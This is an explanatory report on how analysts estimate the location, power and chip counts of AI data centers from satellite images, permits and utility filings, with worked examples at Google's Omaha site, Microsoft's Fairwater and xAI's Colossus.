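# Mapping AI data centers from satellite imagery, permits and power filings

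## What can an outsider see of an AI data center?

An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that house specialized AI chips and have a single operator or chip owner. The largest are among the most expensive construction projects in the world. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by the research institute Epoch AI, puts the cost of Stargate Abilene, a Texas site for OpenAI, at $32 billion and its electricity demand at roughly that of Seattle.

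Companies disclose information about their AI data centers irregularly. A company may announce a number of megawatts without saying which equipment it covers, or an executive may post a chip count on social media. Outside analysts use satellite images, construction permits, utility records and local news to publish estimates of each site's power, chips and opening date. They can do this because a data center uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat that it needs very large equipment, most of which is outdoors.

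### How electricity moves through a site

Electricity usually arrives over transmission lines at 138 kilovolts or more. High voltage reduces losses by keeping the current low, since the loss in a wire grows with the square of the current. But such voltages are dangerous close to buildings, so a large site has a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to between 11 and 33 kilovolts. In the United States a substation is normally an open gray yard of metal frames and boxes, while operators in China and the Gulf often put it under a roof.

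*Datacenter Anatomy Part 1*, a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2024), lists the usual high-voltage transformer at 50 to 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit roughly equal to the megawatt. A campus that needs 150 MW at its peak could run on two 80 MVA transformers, but operators often install a third in case one fails. An analyst who adds up all three would then credit the site with 240 MVA.

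Smaller transformers beside each building lower the voltage again, to 415 volts in the United States. The backup generators stand next to them. Most are 2 to 3 MW diesel units, and a large site commonly has 20 or more in rows along its walls. They take about a minute to reach full output after the grid fails, so batteries inside the building power the servers until then.

Some developers also build onsite power, usually gas turbines, which lets a site open before the utility can connect it. Abilene was to start on turbines and draw on the grid later. From above, turbines look larger than backup generators and have round exhaust stacks. At other sites, no main power source is visible because the power plant is miles away.

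### Where the heat goes

Servers turn nearly all of this electricity into heat. A little energy leaves as signals in their cables, and the rest warms the silicon and copper that the current passes through. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives the working rule that one kilowatt into the IT equipment produces about one kilowatt of heat. Servers that continuously draw 100 MW therefore need machinery that removes about 100 MW of heat.

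Ordinary data centers also have to remove heat, but theirs is spread over more space. Engineers pack AI chips close together so that the chips can exchange data quickly, which concentrates the heat. A rack, the cabinet that holds servers, drew at most 5 to 10 kW in the 2010s and draws 15 to 20 kW in a modern cloud data center. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips, draws about 120 kW. Air cannot carry heat away fast enough at that density, so a liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to a loop of water, which takes it out of the hall.

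The heat then has to reach the atmosphere, which is hard to do indoors. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration unit that stands outside and uses rows of small fans to blow air over hot coils. A water-cooled chiller usually sits in an indoor plant room and sends its heat to a cooling tower on the roof or next to the building, where large fans evaporate some of the water. Some sites have air-cooled condensers, arrays of large fans that evaporate no water but look very much like cooling towers from above.

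Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names this cooling equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Amazon's standard cloud building is an exception. It has no obvious fans outside, but Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as racks grow denser.

### Which megawatts?

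An unlabeled figure in megawatts can mean several things, because servers, cooling and lighting all draw power. IT power is the most electricity that the servers, storage and networking equipment at a site can draw. Total facility power is IT power plus cooling, power conversion losses and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is total facility power divided by IT power when the site runs at full capacity.

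A site with 100 MW of IT power needs 120 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 140 MW at 1.4. Analysts often have to work backward from a known electricity supply to the servers it can run. A supply of 140 MW supports about 117 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.2 and 100 MW at 1.4, so assuming 1.2 instead of 1.4 raises the estimated number of chips by a sixth.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a default PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run their own very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless evidence about a site suggests otherwise. The 1.4 is the average of two figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body that surveys operators, and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. The PUEs that companies publish are normally yearly averages, which tend to be lower than the peak because cooling works hardest on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025.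 Published values are also hard to compare because operators generally count the fans inside servers as IT load. Switching to liquid cooling removes much of that fan power, so it can raise a site's PUE while lowering its electricity use.

IT power is an upper limit, and actual consumption is lower. Ontiveros and colleagues put average use at 50 to 60% of capacity for cloud computing and above 80% for AI training. Epoch AI estimates that at a peak PUE of 1.4, the AI chips themselves draw only about 41% of total facility power. The rest goes to other parts of the servers, network switches, cooling and losses.

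### From a photograph to a chip count

Estimating a site's computing capacity takes seven steps. The result is expressed in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's chips in peak 8-bit computing speed.

| Link | What an analyst can observe | What an analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Location | An address in a permit or news report; freshly cleared land | That the building in the image is the one in the document |
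| Building | Roof outline, generators, substation, stage of construction | That AI servers fill the halls, and whose they are |
| Cooling or electrical capacity | Type and number of cooling units, number and width of fans; transformers; generator ratings in permits | Heat removed per unit; how many units are spares |
| IT power | Nothing directly, unless the company or utility discloses it | Peak PUE or a similar allowance for overhead |
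| Chip type | Nothing from above; now and then a company statement | That the owner installed the chips it was buying a few months earlier |
| Chip count | Nothing from above; now and then a company statement | Power per chip, including its share of the server and network |
| H100-equivalents | The manufacturer's data sheet | That peak 8-bit speed is a fair measure of capacity |

A data center's building reveals less than its size in the image suggests. A hall of ordinary cloud racks and a hall of NVL72 racks can have the same roof but differ several times over in power, so analysts count fans instead of measuring floor area. New construction methods make the building even less informative. *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters* (Bontigui, Wen and Ontiveros, 2026) describes fabric-clad halls that Meta put up at its Prometheus campus in Ohio. Eight were standing by April 2026, after an announcement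 in July 2025. The fabric speeds up only the enclosure, and power, cooling and testing still take as long as before.

After the third link there is little left to photograph, and the estimate rests on engineering ratios and on knowledge of who bought which chips. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, for example, Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's B200. The choice of chip changes the estimate for the 100 MW site from the earlier example. Epoch AI allows 14% on top of server power for switches and other equipment, which leaves about 88 MW for servers. That would run some 730 NVL72 racks, or about 53,000 chips. If the owner had bought the older H100 instead, the same 100 MW would run about 80,000 chips, at the ratio that Ontiveros and colleagues give (20,840 chips on 25.9 MW). If each newer chip has two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, the site has the computing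 power of about 130,000 H100s with the newer chips and 80,000 with the older ones, while the fans on the roof are the same in both cases.

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a broader version of this objection in late 2024, arguing that chip quantity, chip type and power consumption are all difficult to extract from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that the images don't show chips, but argues that they can be used to check visible infrastructure and construction progress and to make broad estimates of capacity. Judging by the seven links, that is the safer position, though analysts can sometimes do better. When a company discloses its chip count, they can work backwards and calculate IT power from the chips. Epoch AI trusts this method more than its cooling estimates and uses it to test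 them.

### What the evidence costs and how fresh it is

The resolution of an image is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Analysts often use free images from Sentinel-2, a set of European satellites with a resolution of 10 metres. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates has a footprint of 100,000 square metres, according to its builder's announcement, so it fills about 1,000 pixels in these images. An analyst can follow the clearing of the land and the outline of the building, but a cooling tower fan 5.5 metres across, like those at a Google site in Omaha, is smaller than one pixel. In a commercial image with a resolution of 30 cm, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. According to the Federation of American Scientists, identifying the main features of a site requires a resolution of 50 cm or finer, and identifying the small fans on air-cooled chillers generally requires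 30 cm or finer.

The commercial prices below come from *Pricing* (2025), the August 2025 price list of SkyFi, which resells images from many operators. The Sentinel-2 intervals come from eoPortal, a catalogue of satellite missions.

| Image | Resolution | Price | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Free | A pass every 5 days; a cloud-free view typically every 15 to 30 days over Europe and Africa |
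| Commercial satellite | 31–50 cm | $8 per km² from the archive, $12 new | On order |
| Commercial, finest satellite class | 16–30 cm | $22.50–35 per km² from the archive, $30 new | On order |
| Aerial photograph | 7.5–15 cm | $35–115 per km², archive only | Whenever an aircraft has covered the area |

Minimum orders matter more than the price per square kilometre. SkyFi's minimum was 5 km² for an archive image and 25 km² for a new one, so a new 30 cm image cost at least $750 even if the site covered only a tenth of the frame. Land Info's *Buying Satellite Imagery* (2024), another reseller's price list, had a 100 km² minimum for new Airbus images, which brought the price of a single 30 cm image to $3,250. Following dozens of sites every month at these prices is expensive, so analysts tend to watch with Sentinel-2 and buy a sharp image when something has changed.

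Satellites can pass over a site many times a day, but a recent picture exists only if somebody ordered one or the operator happened to collect it. Vantor, one of the main operators, advertises up to 15 passes a day over the same spot with its ten satellites. Google Earth offers sharp images for free, but users cannot choose the dates. Clouds block all of these images, but radar works through them, and SkyFi listed a 25 cm radar scene at $3,250. Thermal cameras record heat, which could help show whether a finished building is running. SatVu launched a thermal satellite with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres in March 2026, and Epoch AI already uses drones to take thermal and ordinary video at some sites.

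Collecting documents takes time but little money. Many local governments in the United States publish permits for buildings, water use and air pollution online, and these can contain blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the rating of every generator. Utilities sometimes publish more detail. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published a satellite image on which it had marked two substations for Colossus, a data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, with capacities of 8 MW and 150 MW. Company reports and local newspapers add names and dates. These sources don't follow a regular schedule. A permit appears when a developer applies, and the plans in it may change. For example, Crusoe, the developer of a site called Goodnight in Texas, cut its plan from seven buildings to as few as three or four.

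Announcements need the most checking. Khazna, the company behind the Ajman site, reported on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was still only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

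### Who uses the estimates

Researchers use maps of AI data centers to judge how large a model a company could train, and when. Investors pay for more detailed versions. SemiAnalysis' *Energy Model*, a product for institutions, compares expected data center demand with each utility's forecast.

Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states rose 76% between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. An independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the rise to the data center buildout. Some industry observers blame the regional grid operator's flawed forecasts more than any actual increase in demand. The two sides disagree partly about how many planned sites will actually draw power, and dated images of construction can help settle that question.

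Residents have used the same evidence against a company. In spring 2025, aerial photographs taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center showed 35 gas turbines at the xAI site in Memphis, where, according to the Federation, the company had permission for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from October 2025 shows 12. Governments are also interested in sites abroad, where they cannot request permit files. The Federation recommends that they monitor construction in China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE by satellite. As a precedent for checking compliance with a future AI agreement, it cites the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has its own image analysts for nuclear safeguards.

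## How are sites found and told apart from warehouses, cloud sites and crypto mines?

Analysts usually learn of an AI data center from a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database, and rarely by scanning satellite images at random. Epoch AI learned of the Goodnight site in Texas from Aterio, a firm that keeps a database of data centers, and of Amazon's sites in Mississippi from the New York Times. These sources often name only a city or county, so analysts then have to find the building.

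### From a county to a building

Epoch AI knew that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres. New 30 cm images of the whole county would have cost around $57,000 at SkyFi's prices, so the analysts started with free images in Google Earth. They looked at a large part of the county and saw a wide area of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could be data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center that Epoch AI had already identified in Indiana, so it recorded the site as Amazon's.

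Data centers and warehouses can look the same early in construction. On May 3, 2024, five months before Khazna announced its Ajman data center, the site held two fenced construction yards and some storage units, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nobody could have told from that image what the company would build. Matching a site to a known design is more useful than spotting cleared land, and it works because large cloud companies reuse their designs. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used standard designs and the arrangement of several buildings on one campus to confirm sites in images. This method doesn't work for a company's first building of a new type, because there is no earlier one to compare it with.

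The Federation doubts that satellite images can reveal data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI's work in Madison County doesn't settle the question, because it already had a county and a company name. It came closer to finding sites from scratch in New Albany, Ohio, where its analysts were looking for one part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park and noticed sites belonging to Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Developers gather where land, transmission lines and tax terms suit them, so one known site often leads to others. A map built this way fills in fastest around places analysts already study, and it can miss a lone site in a county no reporter has written about.

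Mistakes are also easier to make in crowded areas. The Federation warns that a substation next to a data hall may serve an unrelated neighbour, and an analyst who assigns it to the wrong building will misjudge that building's power.

When Epoch AI can't find a site in images, it uses AI tools to search for documents, such as permits, that often give a more precise address. Addresses also need checking, because *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* found that they can be out of date or belong to another building on the same campus. It also found that some new sites were missing from the available images.

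### Finding the owner

A developer often buys land through a shell company created for the purpose, so the name on the deed doesn't identify the developer. It may also ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Secrecy keeps sellers from raising the price and competitors from learning the plan.

The county still records the land sale, and a tax abatement (a temporary cut in property tax) generally needs a public vote. In May 2018, for example, Midlothian, Texas, approved more than $10 million in tax breaks for a data center whose developer was called Sharka LLC. Two months later the city disclosed that Sharka was Google. Local reporters follow such votes, so a project's location and purpose can become public well before its owner does.

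Epoch AI uses a tax abatement agreement to link the Goodnight AI site to its developer, Crusoe. Air permit applications can also name a site's owner. Suppliers and grid operators disclose other details. The construction company Mortenson has discussed its work on Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, reported many large data centers among its new loads in 2024.

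The owner of a building may not own the chips inside it, and the owner of the chips may rent them to someone else. Property records show only who owns the building. To learn who owns or uses the chips, analysts depend on announcements of rental deals, which often leave out the site.

### Three features that separate a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data hall and a distribution warehouse are both large buildings with flat, often pale roofs. Epoch AI separates them by looking for three things together:

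- **Outdoor cooling.** Chillers and cooling towers have fans on top, which may appear only as dark holes in coarser images.
- **Backup generators.** These also stand in rows but have no fans on top, which is how the Federation distinguishes them from cooling units.
- **A substation.** Sites with onsite power almost always need one too, because they connect to the grid at some point.

A warehouse typically has only trucks and loading areas along its edges. The combination of chillers, generators and a substation matters because other buildings can have some of these features. A hospital has chillers and generators, and a factory may have a substation.

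A large amount of cooling equipment for a building's size can also indicate a data center. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a survey in which 43% of US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data center with 10,000 H100 chips gives off about 10 MW of heat but needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres, so an array of cooling towers beside it would be unusual for a building that size.

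Smaller sites lack this sign, because cooling towers and large chiller plants only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100s would use air-cooled chillers like those on hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The test also works only late in construction. In the Federation's sequence of construction stages, cooling equipment and substations come after the roof and outer walls, so for months an analyst sees only a shell that could be a warehouse. It misses some finished data centers too, such as Amazon's standard building, which shows no fans. For that building, a match with a known design, like the one in Madison County, is more useful than the list of features.

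### AI data centers and ordinary cloud data centers

An ordinary cloud data center also needs cooling, backup power and a grid connection, so it has the same three features. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI sites from other data centers. Analysts have three partial workarounds.

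Analysts can compare cooling or power with floor area, since AI racks draw several times as much electricity as cloud racks. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* puts the average power density of the American sites it covers at about 1,625 watts per square metre. A 10 MW building of 2,000 square metres would have 5,000. But a site built for AI can have a low density too. Khazna announced 100 MW of capacity on a footprint of 100,000 square metres at Ajman, which it described as the region's first AI-optimized hyperscale data center. That is only 1,000 watts per square metre. A footprint can include yards, offices and plant rooms as well as halls, and a building with two floors has twice the hall space that its roof suggests. A high density is therefore good evidence of AI chips, but a low density doesn't rule them out.

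A building's age and design also help identify AI data centers. Epoch AI mostly limits its database to sites that opened in 2024 or later, to focus on buildings optimized for AI. This rule will miss older halls refitted with AI chips.

The most reliable evidence is disclosure by the companies involved. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the number of chips planned for Stargate Abilene, and Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus sites. Commercial databases now label sites too. *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of how AI affects the power system, used Aterio's database, which classifies data centers by main use and has a category for AI.

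Public evidence that a specific site is used for AI is rare. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) compiled a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*. They examined 2,280 public records on 451 candidates and found site-specific evidence of AI use for 181. They didn't count the rest as ordinary data centers, because the companies may not have disclosed AI use.

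To extend the list, Xie and colleagues trained a model made of many small decision trees on six characteristics: power capacity, power per rack, cooling design, use of liquid cooling, PUE and size. They turned its results into simple threshold rules and tested each rule on companies the model had not seen. For each rule, they measured enrichment, which is the share of known AI sites among the facilities the rule selects divided by their share among all facilities in the test. If 10% of the selected facilities were known AI sites, compared with 2% of all facilities, the enrichment would be 5.

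The model cannot confirm that a site is used for AI. Xie and colleagues call it a screen and give borderline sites a weight between 0 and 1. They warn that this weight is neither a calibrated probability nor the share of a site's electricity that goes to AI. Most of the characteristics cannot be seen from above. An analyst with only a photograph can judge size and some kinds of cooling, but not rack density or PUE, so the method works best for companies that already publish a lot of information.

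### Crypto mines

A bitcoin mine uses as much electricity as a large data center but can do without much of its equipment. Its machines repeatedly guess at a number, and a power cut costs the owner only the income from the lost guesses, so the owner has little reason to buy backup generators. The machines also tolerate warm air, so fans can cool them with outside air, without chillers. Mines typically consist of shipping containers or long sheds with open sides, and they usually have a substation but no backup generators or chillers. Some newer mines cool their machines with liquid and have rows of fans outdoors, which makes them harder to recognise.

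Power data alone would not distinguish AI data centers from crypto mines, because both draw a nearly constant load day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 US Energy Information Administration count of 137 American crypto mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The mines average 75 MW, with up to 500 MW at one site. A thermal image doesn't distinguish the two kinds of site either. SatVu's (2025) image of a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas, shows active cooling systems and substations, which would also appear in an image of an AI site.

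Some crypto mines have become AI data centers. Developers want the land and the grid connection, since a new connection can take years. The conversion adds most of the AI data center features that the mine lacked. At Lake Mariner in New York, for example, TeraWulf mined bitcoin on the grounds of a closed coal power station before it began to put up AI buildings for Fluidstack, a company that rents out AI computing.

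Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner*, an undated note on an image of the site, describes three buildings that appear complete, including their cooling equipment. A fourth was still a shell but had 17 cooling units on its roof, and only the foundations of a fifth were visible. The roof units are the clearest sign of the change from crypto mining to AI, because a typical mine would have no use for them. They were in place before the shell was complete, so the usual order of construction is only a guide.

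Epoch AI estimates that the site has 16 MW of IT power and 20,000 H100-equivalents. At the ratios used earlier for a 100 MW site, 16 MW would run about 13,000 H100s, or newer Nvidia chips equivalent to about 21,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figure therefore implies newer chips, which are not visible in the image.

Helios, in West Texas, followed a similar path. The investment company Galaxy bought it as a bitcoin mine in 2022 and later leased capacity there to CoreWeave, another company that rents out AI chips. Old databases can mislead analysts about sites like these. A "crypto mine" label may have been right when it was entered, and may still be right for part of the campus.

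### Training and serving

Satellite images show almost nothing about whether a site trains models or runs finished ones for users. The same racks can do both, with the same chillers outside, and the owner can switch between them without construction. The Federation concludes that satellite images cannot show what happens inside a data center.

The user of a site can remain uncertain even when the site has been closely studied. On September 3, 2026, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* listed the Nebraska site as owned by Google, with 237 MW of IT power and an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents. It listed the user as Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, but marked that entry "speculative".

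Some studies nevertheless separate training from serving. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) gives the number of chips used for each at individual sites. A language model extracted these numbers from company filings, databases and other documents, so they can be no more accurate than what companies chose to disclose. A site's size is a weak clue to its use. A site of a few megawatts is too small to train the largest models, but one of several hundred megawatts could be used for training or serving.

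### Automated detection

A program that recognises data centers in satellite images could find sites that no document mentions. The Federation considers this "primarily conceptual" for now, because it would need many training images and data centers are hard to tell apart from other industrial buildings. At least one attempt exists, however, a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

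One would expect this from the cooling equipment, but four misses are too few to establish a boundary at 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the threshold rests on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites.

The result measures recall, the share of real data centers that a program finds. The program's usefulness also depends on precision, the share of flagged buildings that are data centers. Precision drops when the target is rare. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low. Suppose there are 1,000 and a program searches a million large buildings. If it finds all 1,000 but wrongly flags 1% of the others, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and only one flagged building in eleven is a data center.

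Something similar happened with oil refineries, which are also large industrial sites with distinctive equipment. *OGNet* (2020) describes a neural network that searched for them in aerial images of the United States. On test images, it found every refinery, and 75% of its detections were correct. When the researchers ran it across the country, it flagged 1,902 places. Manual checks found that 114 were refineries and 336 were petroleum terminals, which store fuel, so about three quarters were neither. It also found only 108 of the 147 refineries in public databases.

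The search was still worthwhile because it found 6 refineries and 142 terminals that those databases lacked, and checking 1,902 images is far less work than searching a country. Koopmanschap and Barten see satellite searches for data centers playing a similar role, as a first filter for sites of about 10 MW and above, which other evidence then has to confirm.

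## How does a photograph of cooling and electrical equipment become a figure in megawatts?

Once analysts have found a site, they usually estimate its power from its cooling equipment, which has to remove about as much heat as the servers draw in electricity. Epoch AI publishes its method in detail. SemiAnalysis also works from satellite images, but it sells its model to companies and keeps its method private.

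### The cooling model

The analyst identifies the type of equipment in the image, counts the units and the fans on each one, and measures the width of the fans and the ground each unit covers. Epoch AI converts these measurements into cooling capacity with a regression, a formula fitted to known examples. The examples are manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products, which list each product's physical features and the heat it can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, the formula uses the number of fans. Cooling towers need a separate formula because their fans are much wider and they remove most of the heat by evaporation.

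Two more formulas turn the heat into electrical power:

*IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

Cooling overhead is the ratio of a site's cooling capacity to its IT power. It is greater than 1 because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Epoch AI expects a site's cooling capacity to be between its IT power and its total facility power, so the overhead should be smaller than the peak PUE. Epoch AI's default PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4 don't suit every site, since sites with air cooling tend to have a higher peak PUE than sites with evaporative cooling.

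A counting mistake matters less when the units are small. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, an entry on a second xAI site near Memphis, records 121 air-cooled chillers on September 8, 2025, and estimates that they could support 200 MW. That is about 1.7 MW per chiller, so missing one lowers the estimate by less than 1%. At a site with seven large cooling towers, missing one lowers the estimate by a seventh.

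Spare cooling units, like spare transformers, cause the opposite error because they look the same as working units from above. The formulas have no separate term for spares, so the estimate will be too high unless the cooling overhead allows for them.

### Google's Omaha site

Epoch AI illustrates the model with Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. Its image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model estimates 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. Epoch AI checked this estimate against a state air permit. Such permits cover cooling towers because the mist that escapes from them leaves fine particles in the air.

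The permit gives a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute, and no figure for heat. Engineers convert one into the other with a unit called the cooling tower ton:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow to tons | 144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 gallons per minute per ton | 48,160 tons |
| One ton in kilowatts | 15,000 British thermal units per hour | 4.396 kW |
| Tons to heat | 48,160 × 4.396 kW | 211.7 MW |

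The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit figure is nominal. Three gallons per minute carry away 15,000 British thermal units per hour only if the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) on its way through the tower. If the water cooled by 12°F, the same flow would remove 254 MW.

There are also two kinds of ton. The refrigeration ton, which Ontiveros and colleagues use for chillers, is 3.517 kW. The cooling tower ton is a quarter larger because it includes the heat that the chiller's compressor adds to the water. Using the refrigeration ton here would give 169 MW.

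A bigger problem is that the permit covers more towers than the photograph shows. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft from Nebraska's environment department, gives the 144,480 gallons per minute as the total for 14 towers at two buildings. Each tower has two cells, or compartments with one fan each, and each cell handles 5,160 gallons per minute. Seven towers would account for half the flow, or about 106 MW. If the model really gave 210.5 MW for seven towers, its estimate would be about twice as high as it should be.

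More likely, 210.5 MW is the model's result for both buildings combined, and Epoch AI's caption is misleading. Epoch AI's entry for the site, updated on September 3, 2026, gives each building 79 MW of IT power. Half of 210.5 MW is about 105 MW, which implies a cooling overhead of 1.33. If one building had 210.5 MW of cooling, the overhead would be 2.7, and more than half of the heat would have to come from something other than the servers. If the figure covers both buildings, the model and the permit both give about 15 MW per tower, or 7.5 MW per fan.

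Even an overhead of 1.33 is higher than Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.2 for Google. At 1.2, a building with 79 MW of IT power would draw 95 MW in total, 10 MW less than its towers could remove. Google may have installed some spare capacity, or Epoch AI may have assumed a higher PUE for this site.

Another public tracker, Cleanview's *Omaha*, lists Building 1 at 87 MW without specifying the kind of power. That lies between Epoch AI's IT power and the total facility power at a PUE of 1.2, so the two trackers' figures may be consistent.

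The state's files also allow a rough check on the capacity of the next buildings. In July 2026, a public notice from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, *Westwood Solutions LLC*, named after the permit holder, proposed 24 more cooling towers with two cells each. If they are the same size as the existing ones, they could support about 270 MW of IT power, compared with the 237 MW that Epoch AI credits to Buildings 3, 4 and 5 together. The notice does not give the size of the new towers or assign them to buildings.

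### Why the same fan can remove twice as much heat

According to Epoch AI, manufacturers' specifications suggest that a unit's actual capacity can be as much as double or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on fan speed, air temperature and water temperature. *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, Jacobs's news report on Epoch AI's project, attributes the range to fan speed alone, but air and water temperature also affect capacity.

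A fan that cools without evaporating water removes heat by pushing air past hot pipes, which warms the air. The heat removed per second is the mass of air moved per second, multiplied by the rise in its temperature and by the heat a kilogram of air absorbs per degree. A fan 6.1 metres across that moves air at 8 metres per second moves about 280 kg of air per second, and removes about 2.8 MW if the air warms by 10°C. At half the speed it would remove 1.4 MW, and at full speed with a rise of 15°C, 4.2 MW. A photograph shows the width of the fan but not its speed or the temperature of the air.

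The power a fan needs grows with the cube of its speed, so Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that slowing it by 10% cuts its electricity use by 27%. At half speed it needs only an eighth of the power. An owner who wants low electricity bills may therefore buy more fans than necessary and run them all slowly, which makes the site look from above like one with a larger load.

A chiller removes less heat on a hot day or when it has to deliver colder water. Ontiveros and colleagues describe conventional air-cooled halls that use water at 7°C, a temperature carried over from office buildings, although servers tolerate warmer conditions. The same chiller could serve a larger load in a hall that accepts warmer water. Cooling towers lose capacity in humid weather because water evaporates more slowly.

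For one Omaha building, the full range would be about 40 to 158 MW of IT power. Epoch AI has not found errors that large in practice, and documents such as the Nebraska permit can narrow the range. But an estimate based only on the cooling model is uncertain even when the analyst has counted every fan correctly. For Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis site, the Federation of American Scientists says Epoch AI's calculations ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW.

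### The Fairwater mistake

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error than misjudging its operating point. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower formula to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW. Epoch considered this unrealistic for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

The two are easy to confuse from above. According to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025), hot water flows to cooling "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across, cool it before it returns. The water circulates in a closed loop without evaporating. A satellite image shows long rows of large round fans, much like those on the Omaha towers.

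The Omaha figures show where a number like 1.5 GW comes from. Each 5.5-metre tower fan there accounts for about 7.5 MW. If capacity grows with the area the fan sweeps, a 6.1-metre tower fan would remove about 9.2 MW, and 172 of them would remove about 1.6 GW. A tower fan removes this much heat only because water evaporates into the air it moves. A dry fan of the same width can only warm the air, so at the 2.8 MW per fan from the earlier example, 172 dry fans would remove about 480 MW.

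A check against floor area would also have caught the mistake. Microsoft says the three buildings total 1.2 million square feet, or about 111,000 square metres. A load of 1.5 GW would mean about 13,500 watts per square metre, eight times the American average in the previous section. As of July 25, 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* lists the first building at 369 MW of IT power, or about 440 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.2. That fits the rough figure for dry fans and is a better fit for the floor area, at about 3,300 watts of IT power per square metre.

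Epoch AI bases the 369 MW on satellite images of the construction, company disclosures, regulatory filings and data on chips, and does not list the cooling model as evidence. The wrong identification would have been harder to notice at a site with less evidence of this kind, or if the result had been too high by a factor of two instead of four.

Analysts can check the type of cooling equipment using Epoch AI's drone videos, which show it from the side, or air permits. The Nebraska document lists every cooling tower as a source of emissions, but a dry array releases no mist and would not normally be listed. An array of large fans is therefore probably dry if the permit lists no cooling towers.

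Cooling equipment can also change while a site is running. Colossus 1 had both air-cooled chillers and cooling towers, so an analyst had to apply both formulas and add the results. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* records that in September 2025 xAI was removing chillers and installing towers. Epoch AI cut its IT power estimate for the site from 340 MW to 268 MW, then restored it in November. By February 2026 xAI had disconnected or removed all the chillers. Anyone who counted both the old chillers and the unfinished towers during the changeover would have overestimated the site's usable cooling.

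### Substations as a second route

Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its electrical equipment, without having to account for weather or fan speed. A substation's transformers limit how much grid power the site can receive. If analysts know or can estimate the transformers' combined rating, they can divide it by the peak PUE to get the IT power that the grid connection could support.

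The Federation distinguishes substations from switchyards, which route power between lines without changing its voltage. The two look alike from above, except that switchyards generally have no transformers. An analyst who mistakes a switchyard for a substation may count the same electricity twice.

Analysts can estimate a substation's capacity by comparing its size with that of a substation whose capacity is known, as at Colossus 1. The Memphis utility marked two substations on its 2024 image, an 8 MW one northeast of the site and a 150 MW one, then still planned, to the northwest. An image from October 19, 2025, shows another substation to the southeast, roughly the same size as the northwestern one. The Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

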